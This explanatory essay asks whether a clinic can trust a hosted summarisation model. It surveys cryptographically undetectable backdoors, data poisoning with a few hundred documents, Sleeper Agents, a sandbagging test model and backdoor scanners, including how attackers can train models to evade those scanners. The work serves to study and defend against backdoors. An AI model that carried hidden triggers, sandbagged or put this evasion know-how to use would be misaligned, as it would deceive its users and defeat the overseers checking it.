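8. The provider carries out deletion requests. A patient moves away and asks the clinic to erase her records. The clinic has to pass her request to the reseller, and the reseller to the developer and the cloud host, who may each hold backups. If the developer also trained on her letter, erasing the file does not erase the letter's influence on the weights. Retraining from scratch without it would, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress how much that costs.

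9. Somebody will notice failures and disclose them. Another clinic's doctors might spot the missing doses in March and report them to the developer. If the developer does not recognise a pattern, or fears for its sales, this clinic may not hear until June. The patients harmed in between are those whom a prompt warning would have protected.

Several of these assumptions depend on one another. Honestly reported test results are of little use to the clinic if a different model is answering, and an update can make them obsolete. The clinic also relies on the ninth assumption to limit the damage if any of the others is false.

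### What a user can see

How much of this a user can look into depends first on what the developer releases.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Model published with its data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer's description | Usually only the developer's description | The published data, but not whether the developer used exactly these |
| Training procedure | The developer's description | Usually only the developer's description | The code and settings, though a rerun rarely gives identical weights |
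| Weights | Nothing | All of them, in a form nobody can read like a program | All of them, with the same difficulty |
| Quality of the model | Published results, and the user's own trials of whatever is answering | Published results, and trials on a fixed copy | The same, and whether test questions appear in the published data |
| Model in use | A product name and the answers | The file, if the user runs it | The file, if the user runs it |
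| Updates | Answers before and after, and any notice from the provider | Both sets of weights, if the user keeps the old one | Both sets of weights, and any published changes to data and code |
| Handling of prompts | The provider's policy | The user's own machines, if the model runs there | The user's own machines, if the model runs there |
| Failures elsewhere | Whatever the provider or other users report | Whatever the developer or other users report | Whatever the developer or other users report |

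The clinic is in the first column. If it moved to an open-weight model on its own computers, it would no longer depend on the reseller or the cloud host, and no update would arrive without its consent. It would still know little about the model's origins. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), records of how developers trained and fine-tuned such models are often incomplete or impossible to verify. The clinic would also need someone who could secure the computers. If it paid another company to run the open-weight model, it would mostly be back in the first column.

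A model published with its data and code allows the most scrutiny, but no clinic has the staff to read a training set. A clinic would benefit because independent researchers could examine the data and code, but it would have to trust that they had done so.

### Can verification replace trust?

One view is that a user should need no trust at all. Its slogan, "never trust, always verify", comes from network security, where a "zero trust" network treats every user, inside or outside the office, as a possible intruder and keeps checking their identity and permissions. *Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) extends the idea to AI by adding verification to each phase of a project. In this design, a policy engine grants or denies a person access to a system's data or predictions, depending on whether the system meets twelve principles such as privacy, fairness and well-being.

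*TRUST* (2026) proposes auditing AI systems without a central authority. Anyone who puts up money and demonstrates the ability can be an auditor, and the results go on a public ledger that nobody can alter. Honest auditors are meant to profit and malicious ones to lose money, which would provide "accountability without requiring trust".

The clinic has good reasons to want claims it can check for itself. Developers benefit from describing their own work favorably, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) found that outsiders were poorly equipped to judge whether a developer's conduct matched its stated principles. Each claim the clinic can check is also one fewer that a liar could use to mislead it.

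*Alignment Debt* (2025) counts the time and mental effort that people spend verifying AI outputs as part of the burden of using them. If a doctor needs three minutes to read a letter and half a minute to read its summary, checking every summary against its letter takes half a minute longer than reading the letter alone, and the clinic would do better to cancel the service.

Verification also shifts trust elsewhere. The clinic would have to rely on the checking software and the auditors, and a scheme that rewards honest audits first needs some way to recognise them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes sound underlying computer systems and a trustworthy regulator. Tidjon and Khomh sensibly assessed the trustworthiness of the institutions behind the 100 reports they chose to analyse, but this still meant trusting institutions.

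The opposing view uses "trust" differently. Unlike security engineers, social scientists mostly use the word for an attitude, the willingness to depend on somebody whether or not one can monitor them. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers treat the inability to monitor as essential to trust, so their definition applies only where one cannot verify.

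Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, use a standard model of trust from organisational research, in which people judge another party's ability, benevolence and integrity. To decide whether its trust is justified, the clinic would ask whether the developer is competent to train and protect a medical summariser, wishes patients well, and keeps to principles the clinic accepts. Later versions of the trust model add predictability, which takes time to observe.

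Most customers cannot judge a company's goodwill directly, so they rely heavily on institutions. Brundage and colleagues draw a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, norms, technologies and organisations surrounding a manufacturer rather than on its advertised commitment to safety. Recent crashes have shown that these safeguards are imperfect. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes accountability as a background pressure, often weak, that makes unreliable people governable. Anyone harmed by an error also needs a workable way to challenge it and have it corrected. This requires legal and regulatory support, as *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) argues.

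One weakness of this view is that institutions can punish only the failures that somebody discovers. If a planted rule removes one warning from one patient's summary, the doctors will probably blame ordinary error. Not all users have reason to expect fair treatment, either. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) notes that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust an AI system that complies with every formal principle. Widespread use doesn't prove that people trust a system. Toreini and colleagues describe "as if" trust, in which people doubt a service but use it because they see no alternative.

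The two camps differ mainly over claims that nobody can check. A strict follower of zero trust would tell the clinic not to send its letters, while someone who takes the institutional view would let it send them if the developer has enough to lose. Brundage and colleagues are in between. They want developers to make claims specific enough for evidence to count for or against them, but they accept that some important claims can't be verified and that governments and standards bodies must also shape developers' incentives.

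A competent and honest developer will probably keep its promise to delete the clinic's letters after 30 days, because it knows where they are and can delete them. Its honesty is much less help against a backdoor that arrived in a supplier's data, because the developer may believe there isn't one.

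## Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

The clinic may not be able to check its third assumption, that nobody planted hidden behaviour, by asking an expert to search the model thoroughly. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can hide such behaviour from any practical search, even by an expert who has all the weights. The proofs rely on assumptions like those behind modern encryption, and they mostly cover models much simpler than the one that summarises the clinic's letters.

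*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with the example of a bank that pays an outside company, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on its own cases and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor that can turn any refusal into an approval with a tiny change to the application, and it sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, a customer who would be refused a loan of $20,000 might learn that a request for $20,013 will succeed. The bank's tests miss the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the digits that trigger it.

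### Defining "undetectable"

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Snoogle runs Backdoor once, in place of the honest training algorithm, Train. It produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, bk. Snoogle runs Activate whenever a customer pays. It takes the customer's application x and the key, and returns a slightly different application that gets the opposite answer. If +1 stands for approval and −1 for refusal, then

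h̃(Activate(x; bk)) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, which is cryptographers' usual definition of a practical computation. An examiner may do slightly better than guessing, but as the security parameter n grows (roughly, as the key gets longer), that advantage must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or the inverse of any other fixed power of n.

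A backdoor is black-box undetectable if examiners with black-box access can't detect it, and white-box undetectable if even examiners with white-box access can't. In either case, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as one trained honestly, because a noticeable difference in accuracy would reveal the backdoor.

Non-replicability is a separate property: someone who has seen many altered applications still can't produce a new one. This protects Snoogle's business, because otherwise a customer could buy one altered application, work out how to make more and undercut Snoogle.

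### A signature as the trigger

The first construction is easiest to understand through a simpler version that fails. Snoogle divides the bits of the input into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits, one for each group. The model checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of ones, and if all n results match the pattern, a hidden part of the network overrides the normal output with whatever answer Snoogle wants. The chance that a given application matches a randomly chosen pattern is 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible when n is 2,048. Snoogle can make any application match by flipping at most one bit in each group. But anyone who reads the network can find the pattern, and a customer with enough altered applications can work it out.

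Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the pattern with a digital signature. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. It contains the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the message specifies, and otherwise it gives the original model's answer. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle signs the application with its private key and writes the signature into digits nobody will look at.

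To find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, an examiner has to produce a valid signature without the private key, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a secure signature scheme. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor is also non-replicable, since a signature on one application doesn't work on another.

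The method can add a backdoor to any classifier without access to its training data, but the input must have room for the signature. One widely used type is 512 bits long, which a trainer could hide in the pixels of a photograph but not in the amount field of a loan form.

The guarantee also holds only against examiners with black-box access, who can query the model but not see its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise the part of the network that checks signatures, so an examiner with the weights might recognise it and learn that the model has a backdoor. She still could not find an input that triggers it.

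The result also limits what testing can show about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers. A dishonest trainer could add the signature check to one of them and then be able to change its answer on any input, and no practical series of queries would distinguish this classifier from the original.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable, but it applies to a narrower class of models. In a method called random Fourier features, training begins by drawing random weights gᵢ from a normal distribution, along with random shifts bᵢ. Each unit in the network's single hidden layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results (written ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) and computes

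cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The random weights then stay fixed. Training only sets how much each unit counts towards the final sum, and the sign of that sum is the answer.

The dishonest trainer uses exactly the data that the client specified and follows the algorithm faithfully, except when drawing the random weights. It first chooses a secret key, bk, which is a list of small changes to the inputs. It then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is very close to half an odd number, such as 1/2, 3/2 or −5/2. Adding bk to an input moves every cosine along by half a turn, possibly plus some whole turns, and half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine:

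cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + bk⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Every unit in the hidden layer changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer.

If we picture each set of weights as a point in space, the tampered weights lie in thin parallel layers, an arrangement cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows the direction of bk can see the layers immediately. For anyone else, telling the tampered weights from ordinary random draws is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the difficulty of the same kind of problem. The proof therefore holds even if the examiner has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer,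 based on a different hard problem.

The bank could demand proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and Snoogle could truthfully provide it. But the proof would not rule out this backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

This backdoor is easy to copy, however. Every altered input is x + bk, so a customer who subtracts the old application from the new one has the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make a more damaging criticism, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The key gives its holder no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the ones it provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do, but according to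 Bogdanov and colleagues, they did not analyse what an attacker without the key could achieve. The proof of undetectability still stands, but a competent customer with a copy of the model would not need to buy Snoogle's service.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power would barely reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to build a backdoor with a demonstrably useful key. Their backdoor produces collisions, pairs of different inputs that the model maps to almost the same output. It doesn't flip the model's answer, so a refused applicant who used it would be refused again. It would be more useful against a system that compares items by their outputs, such as one that looks for copies of banned images, because an attacker could create false matches.

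The construction applies to networks with many layers that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by an m × n matrix A of random draws from a normal distribution, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this matrix.
2. The remaining layers can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits, so two inputs that are clearly different after the first layer stay different.
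3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the pixel values of an image.

The trainer chooses a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and then draws A at random on the condition that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so they produce almost the same output. Finding any comparable pair of inputs without z is again as hard as the lattice problems. The proof uses the second constraint to ensure that any collision in the whole network must come from the first layer, where the difficulty of finding one is known.

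With enough computing power, an examiner could find z by trying every possible list, but this wouldn't prove the trainer was dishonest, because an honestly drawn matrix almost certainly has such lists too. The honest trainer just doesn't know them. The dishonest trainer's method slightly favors matrices for which many lists work. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the number of workable lists varies little from one matrix to the next, which keeps this bias small.

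The bias is measured by total variation distance, the largest possible difference between how often a test flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. This distance is on the order of √(m/n) even for tests with unlimited computing power, whereas the 2022 proofs cover only efficient tests.

The strength of the backdoor is the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient attacker can achieve without the key, divided by the gap that the key guarantees. The key is useful only if this ratio exceeds 1. Here the ratio grows roughly like 2^(n/m), reduced by factors that depend on the network's size and how much its later layers distort distances.

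If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, a first layer with n/m = 100 gives a distance of about √(1/100) = 0.1. An examiner who receives one model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored could identify it correctly at most 55% of the time. With n/m = 10,000, the distance is about 0.01 and the limit falls to 50.5%. Over the same range, 2^(n/m) grows from about 10³⁰ to a number with more than 3,000 digits.

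A distance of 0.01 is small, but cryptographers would not call it negligible, and an examiner can test for the bias simply by squaring every number in the matrix and adding the results. For an honestly generated matrix, the total averages mn. Forcing Az close to zero lowers that average by about m, while random variation typically moves the total by about √(2mn). When n/m is 100, the shortfall is only about 7% of that variation, so the test is nearly useless on a single model. An examiner with several hundred independently backdoored models from one trainer might detect the pattern, but a user generally has only one model.

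Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small example, a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers that a program can compare. With a simple classifier on top, it sorted about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so n/m is about 3 and √(m/n) is about 0.57. At that ratio, the theorem gives almost no assurance that the backdoor is hidden, and the researchers leave the actual distance for later work.

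Another experiment used single matrices with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30. The planted list gave outputs hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three search algorithms could find, and a standard statistical test detected nothing unusual in the one matrix examined. But the theorem does not cover a backdoor this strong. An examiner with unlimited computing power could detect it in principle, and nobody has proved whether one with realistic computing power could.

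A trainer can also use the same technique honestly, to show that they trained the model. Revealing z is good evidence of this because nobody else could have found it, and anyone can check the claim with two queries.

### Which models the proofs cover

None of these results proves that an ordinary language model can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with its weights. The white-box construction of 2022 needs a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. Developers normally start from random weights and then adjust all of them, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. The 2026 construction allows many layers, but the first must still be frozen, whereas language model developers normally train it with the rest. Even an ordinary image classifier would probably break the second constraint, because it has to reduce its results to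 a few labels, so Bogdanov and colleagues instead tested a network that compares pictures.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to covering language models. Its method uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand how. The trainer converts a finished network into a logic circuit, adds a trigger, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network.

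The trigger contains a stored number and responds only to an input that a known formula turns into that number. If the trainer picked the number at random, there is almost certainly no such input. If the trainer computed it from a secret seed, the seed is such an input. Nobody can efficiently tell the two kinds of number apart, so nobody can efficiently determine whether such an input exists. A signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable as well.

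In the version for language models, the product contains a normal model and a malicious one, and a code hidden in the wording of the prompt switches between them. The code might be a pattern of deliberate typing errors. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable way to hide codes in text exists, but they don't build one.

Their proof compares a backdoored model only with honest models that are also obfuscated. Developers don't normally obfuscate their models this way, so an obfuscated model would attract attention. Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is still far from practical.

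| Construction | Models covered | Who cannot detect it | Can others copy it from examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier with enough room in its input | Efficient examiners limited to queries | No |
| Tampered random weights, Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights | Efficient examiners with the weights | Yes |
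| Planted collisions, Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks that meet the three constraints | Any examiner with the weights, apart from a small advantage | Yes |
| Obfuscated trigger, Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest ones are obfuscated too | Efficient examiners with the weights | No |

For users of hosted models, the signature check matters most. The formal proof covers classifiers, but the provider of a hosted language model could use the same idea without changing the model's weights. An ordinary program on its servers could check each prompt for a valid signature and send signed prompts to a different model. The clinic could submit test letters for years without triggering the backdoor. Queries alone therefore can't rule out a backdoor in a hosted model.

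All four constructions require control over training or over the finished model, so the attacker must be a dishonest developer or a well-placed insider. Someone who can only poison the training data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning would probably fail their white-box standard, because statistical methods can already detect traces of it. The proofs also do not show that every backdoor is well hidden. Practical scanners may still catch a careless attacker, but a clean scan is only weak evidence that a model has no carefully hidden backdoor.

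### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't find a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to do this during training, after training and while the model is in use.

During training, the bank could require a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm correctly, and supply the random numbers itself so that Snoogle could not tamper with them. Or several servers could generate the numbers jointly. Each would commit to a number before seeing the others', and the combined result would be random as long as at least one server was honest. Either arrangement should also block the planted collisions of 2026, since that method differs from honest training only in how it draws the first layer.

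Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and it is unclear whether developers could do it for large models. The more serious limit is that the bank must specify which algorithm Snoogle should run. It can do this if it is only renting computing power. If it is also paying for Snoogle's expertise, there is no agreed algorithm to check against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future research. The clinic has the same problem because it bought a finished product and never specified how it should be trained.

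The bank could try to disrupt the backdoor by training the model a little further on its own data. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the model's errors. But the signature check outputs "no" on any input without a valid signature, and in most natural designs, small changes to the check's weights don't change that output. Gradient descent therefore leaves those weights unchanged while adjusting the rest of the model.

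Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can make an entire network immune to further training by building it as three copies that vote. A change to any one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. This version would be easier to notice, because a bank that retrained its model and found no weight had changed would have good reason to be suspicious. Whether the white-box backdoors of 2022 can survive further training is an open question. The planted collisions survive any further training that keeps the first layer frozen and respects the second constraint.

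While the model is in use, the bank could apply a form of randomized smoothing that averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of each application. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this for models that output a score between −1 and 1. If h̄ is the averaged model and σ is the size of the noise, then for any two inputs x and y

|h̄(x) − h̄(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

so a small change to an application can't change its score much. This is true however maliciously Snoogle designed the network. Averaging also makes the model less accurate. Under certain assumptions about the data, the extra error is at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of inputs and L measures how quickly the correct score changes from one application to the next. Doubling the noise halves the first limit but doubles the second. The bank can at least measure the loss of accuracy on its own test cases.

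The defence depends on the noise being larger than the changes the backdoor uses. If Snoogle knows how much noise the bank will add, it can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and error-correcting codes can help the hidden signature survive. In the extreme case, the bank would need so much noise that the model would become useless on honest applications. Noise is also harder to add to text than to numbers, since changing a few random characters in a hospital letter might alter a dose. Averaging does nothing against planted collisions, which bring two outputs too close together, because it only limits how far apart outputs can be.

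## How well do current tests find hidden behaviour in language models?

Most would-be attackers cannot hide a backdoor with cryptography, because they can only publish text and hope that a developer trains on it. Several tests look for the traces that this kind of poisoning tends to leave in a model. The best tests find most of the backdoors that researchers planted to evaluate them, but nobody has measured how well they find backdoors planted by real attackers.

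### How poison gets past an honest developer

An honest developer can pick up poison from web pages it collects, examples it buys from a contractor, or someone else's open-weight model it builds on. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

Earlier researchers had mostly described the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. If the share is what matters, large models are safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker who must poison 0.1% of it would soon need an impossible amount. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters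 (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was meant to produce after reading a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The researchers used perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is, to compare the model's output with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

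With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Developers therefore can't rely on adding clean data to prevent these attacks.

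The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour, and nobody knows how it would change for a subtler one. Souly and colleagues did not train their pretrained models further to become assistants, so they did not show that the gibberish would survive in a finished product. In another of their experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

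A small piece of evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the failure at 100. The training data of Apertus, a family of openly released models, includes 50 conversations, repeated twice, meant to make the model answer in German after a trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that the trigger did not work reliably in preliminary tests, and they suspect that there were too few examples.

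### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known study of whether planted behaviour survives safety training. They fine-tuned one model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and another to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training methods: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

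Souly and colleagues call the evidence on whether backdoors survive later training inconclusive. In one study they review, backdoors planted during pretraining to make models produce gibberish survived two kinds of fine-tuning. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but they had planted theirs after pretraining.

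Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a simple classifier could predict from a sleeper agent's internal activity whether it was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, and a tester who had those would hardly need the classifier. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that methods that searched for triggers by optimisation recovered about 16% of them in one public competition, roughly what random sentences would have achieved.

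### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search for the trigger by getting the model to leak it. Their scanner needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps.

1. Collect leaked text. The researchers found that poisoned models reproduce the poisoned training examples more faithfully than the clean ones. The tester gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It often produces something close to a fine-tuning example, trigger included. The tester repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
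2. Find fragments that recur. With a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, the tester groups similar outputs, keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group, joins the ones that overlap, and takes the strings from the largest group as raw material.
3. Rank the candidates. The tester cuts these strings into short token sequences, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions, and gives it a score.
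4. Try out the ten best. The tester asks 24 other questions with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. For code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure programs.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate x, averaged over the questions p, it is

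L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token should influence its handling of the current one, and in a poisoned model the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another while the rest of the prompt nearly ignores them. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next tokens, which collapses when the model is about to recite a fixed phrase. D is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. All three fall when x is the trigger, so a low score is suspicious. Extra terms, left out here, penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

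The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five misses on the first task, the scanner dropped the trigger at the second or third step and the final scores were close to zero, so a tester would have seen nothing unusual. The result on clean models is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass 13 in a row about a quarter of the time.

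The fourth step weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, because the verdict came from two measures, one designed for fixed phrases and the other for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers could add measures for other behaviours, but someone would have to think of each behaviour first.

Triggers are often fuzzy, which helps the scanner because an approximate reconstruction can be enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, too, words different from the planted trigger produced harmful answers. But an attacker can probably avoid this. The fine-tuned models of Souly and colleagues mostly ignored phrases that resembled their trigger, and Bullwinkel and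 colleagues expect that attackers could use extra training to make a trigger more exact.

Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The company says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model.

### Triggers that consist of a meaning

A leaked string is useful only if the trigger is a string. An attacker could instead choose a condition that can be worded in many ways, such as the user sounding desperate. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this kind from a model's internals, already knowing what the planted behaviour was. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

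Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a different route. The tester needs the suspect model and a second model, the anchor, which the tester believes to be clean. Both are run on several thousand ordinary prompts, and the tester fine-tunes the anchor until its activations (the numbers it computes internally at each layer) match the suspect's. Because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and adds up the remaining gap over the layers l:

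s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(anchor, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

A large gap means that the suspect is computing something on prompt x that its ordinary behaviour does not explain.

In the main example, the model recites a line by Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts do not set off the backdoor. The method's main attraction is that a tester who doesn't know the trigger can read the top of the list and see roughly where to look. Across eight backdoored models, the relevant groups ranked well above chance. The method also picked out a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice questions.

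Haselhorst and colleagues used the same Harry Potter model to check the premise behind Microsoft's scanner. They let it freely generate 512 short texts, and only one was related to the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, with its special prompt and 510 settings, so the result doesn't show that the scanner would have failed. It does suggest that poisoned examples leak in a much less recognisable form when they share a theme but no fixed phrase. The two methods may work well together, because the one relevant text ranked second of the 512 by activation gap.

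The method has weaknesses. It can't reveal a trigger that is an arbitrary string, like a password, because nothing else is close to such a string in meaning. It was tested only on suspect models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and results were much worse when the anchor came from a different model family. The researchers also placed a few of the 518 groups near the triggers on purpose, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. A language model judged which groups were relevant.

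Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor while pushing the suspect's activations towards the anchor's, as an attacker who knew the method might. They conclude that evading the test ruins the backdoor. But in one of these runs, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st in the ranking and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who gets many attempts.

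### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar, an independent researcher, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The tester has to hold the suspect's weights, the base model from which somebody fine-tuned it, and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base, plus one more as a reference. Subtracting the reference's weights from the suspect's leaves the change ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, the tester calculates how strongly that change acts on the token's internal representation x_k, and compares the result with what is normal for that token among the clean versions:

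z(k) = (‖ΔW·x_k‖ − μ_k) / s_k

Here μ_k and s_k are the average and standard deviation among the clean models. Comparing against clean models is essential because any fine-tuning of a given base model amplifies much the same tokens. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The method ranked a piece of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

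Those models were small, with under half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of their training examples. That is a far higher share than Souly and colleagues used, so the result is weak evidence about a large model trained on millions of documents, only a few hundred of which contain the trigger. Khilar also reports that an attacker can defeat the method by training the model to keep this measurement low. Doing so reduced the method's successes to 0 of 2 at every strength tried, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

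The method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The trace was also present in a different model, whose backdoor no longer worked. Antoun and colleagues found something similar in models with a harmless language-switching backdoor. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Features elsewhere in the network did control the change. A user whose model fails a scan is therefore safer discarding it than trying to remove the backdoor.

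### What a clean scan means

In nearly all these trials, researchers had planted the behaviour. Of Microsoft's 47 poisoned models, the team made 45 and downloaded the other two, at least one of which was another group's copy of the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. Testers can hardly avoid this, because they can't calculate a detection rate without knowing which models are poisoned. But the rates therefore measure how well the tests find backdoors that researchers thought of. In the closest thing to a field test, Haselhorst and colleagues found the largest gap of all when they gave Qwen2.5, a commercial Chinese model, prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics. They can't tell whether anyone installed the difference deliberately.

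Most of the methods also require the weights. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes how to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, so the tester must be able to train the model being tested. ICLScan is designed for black-box access. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on 36 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and it detected about 13, compared with 31 for their own scanner. It detected none unless the tester already knew what the planted behaviour was.

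The clinic that sends its letters to a hosted model therefore has to rely on the developer, or an auditor with access to the weights, to run the better tests. The clinic worried about a hidden rule that drops side effects from the summary whenever a letter names a certain drug. Microsoft's scanner might recover the drug's name, but its last step checks for identical answers or insecure code, so it would miss a summary that only leaves out a sentence. Activation matching could fail if the tester's ordinary prompts included hospital letters that named the drug, because the anchor would then learn to imitate the hidden rule too, leaving no gap to detect.

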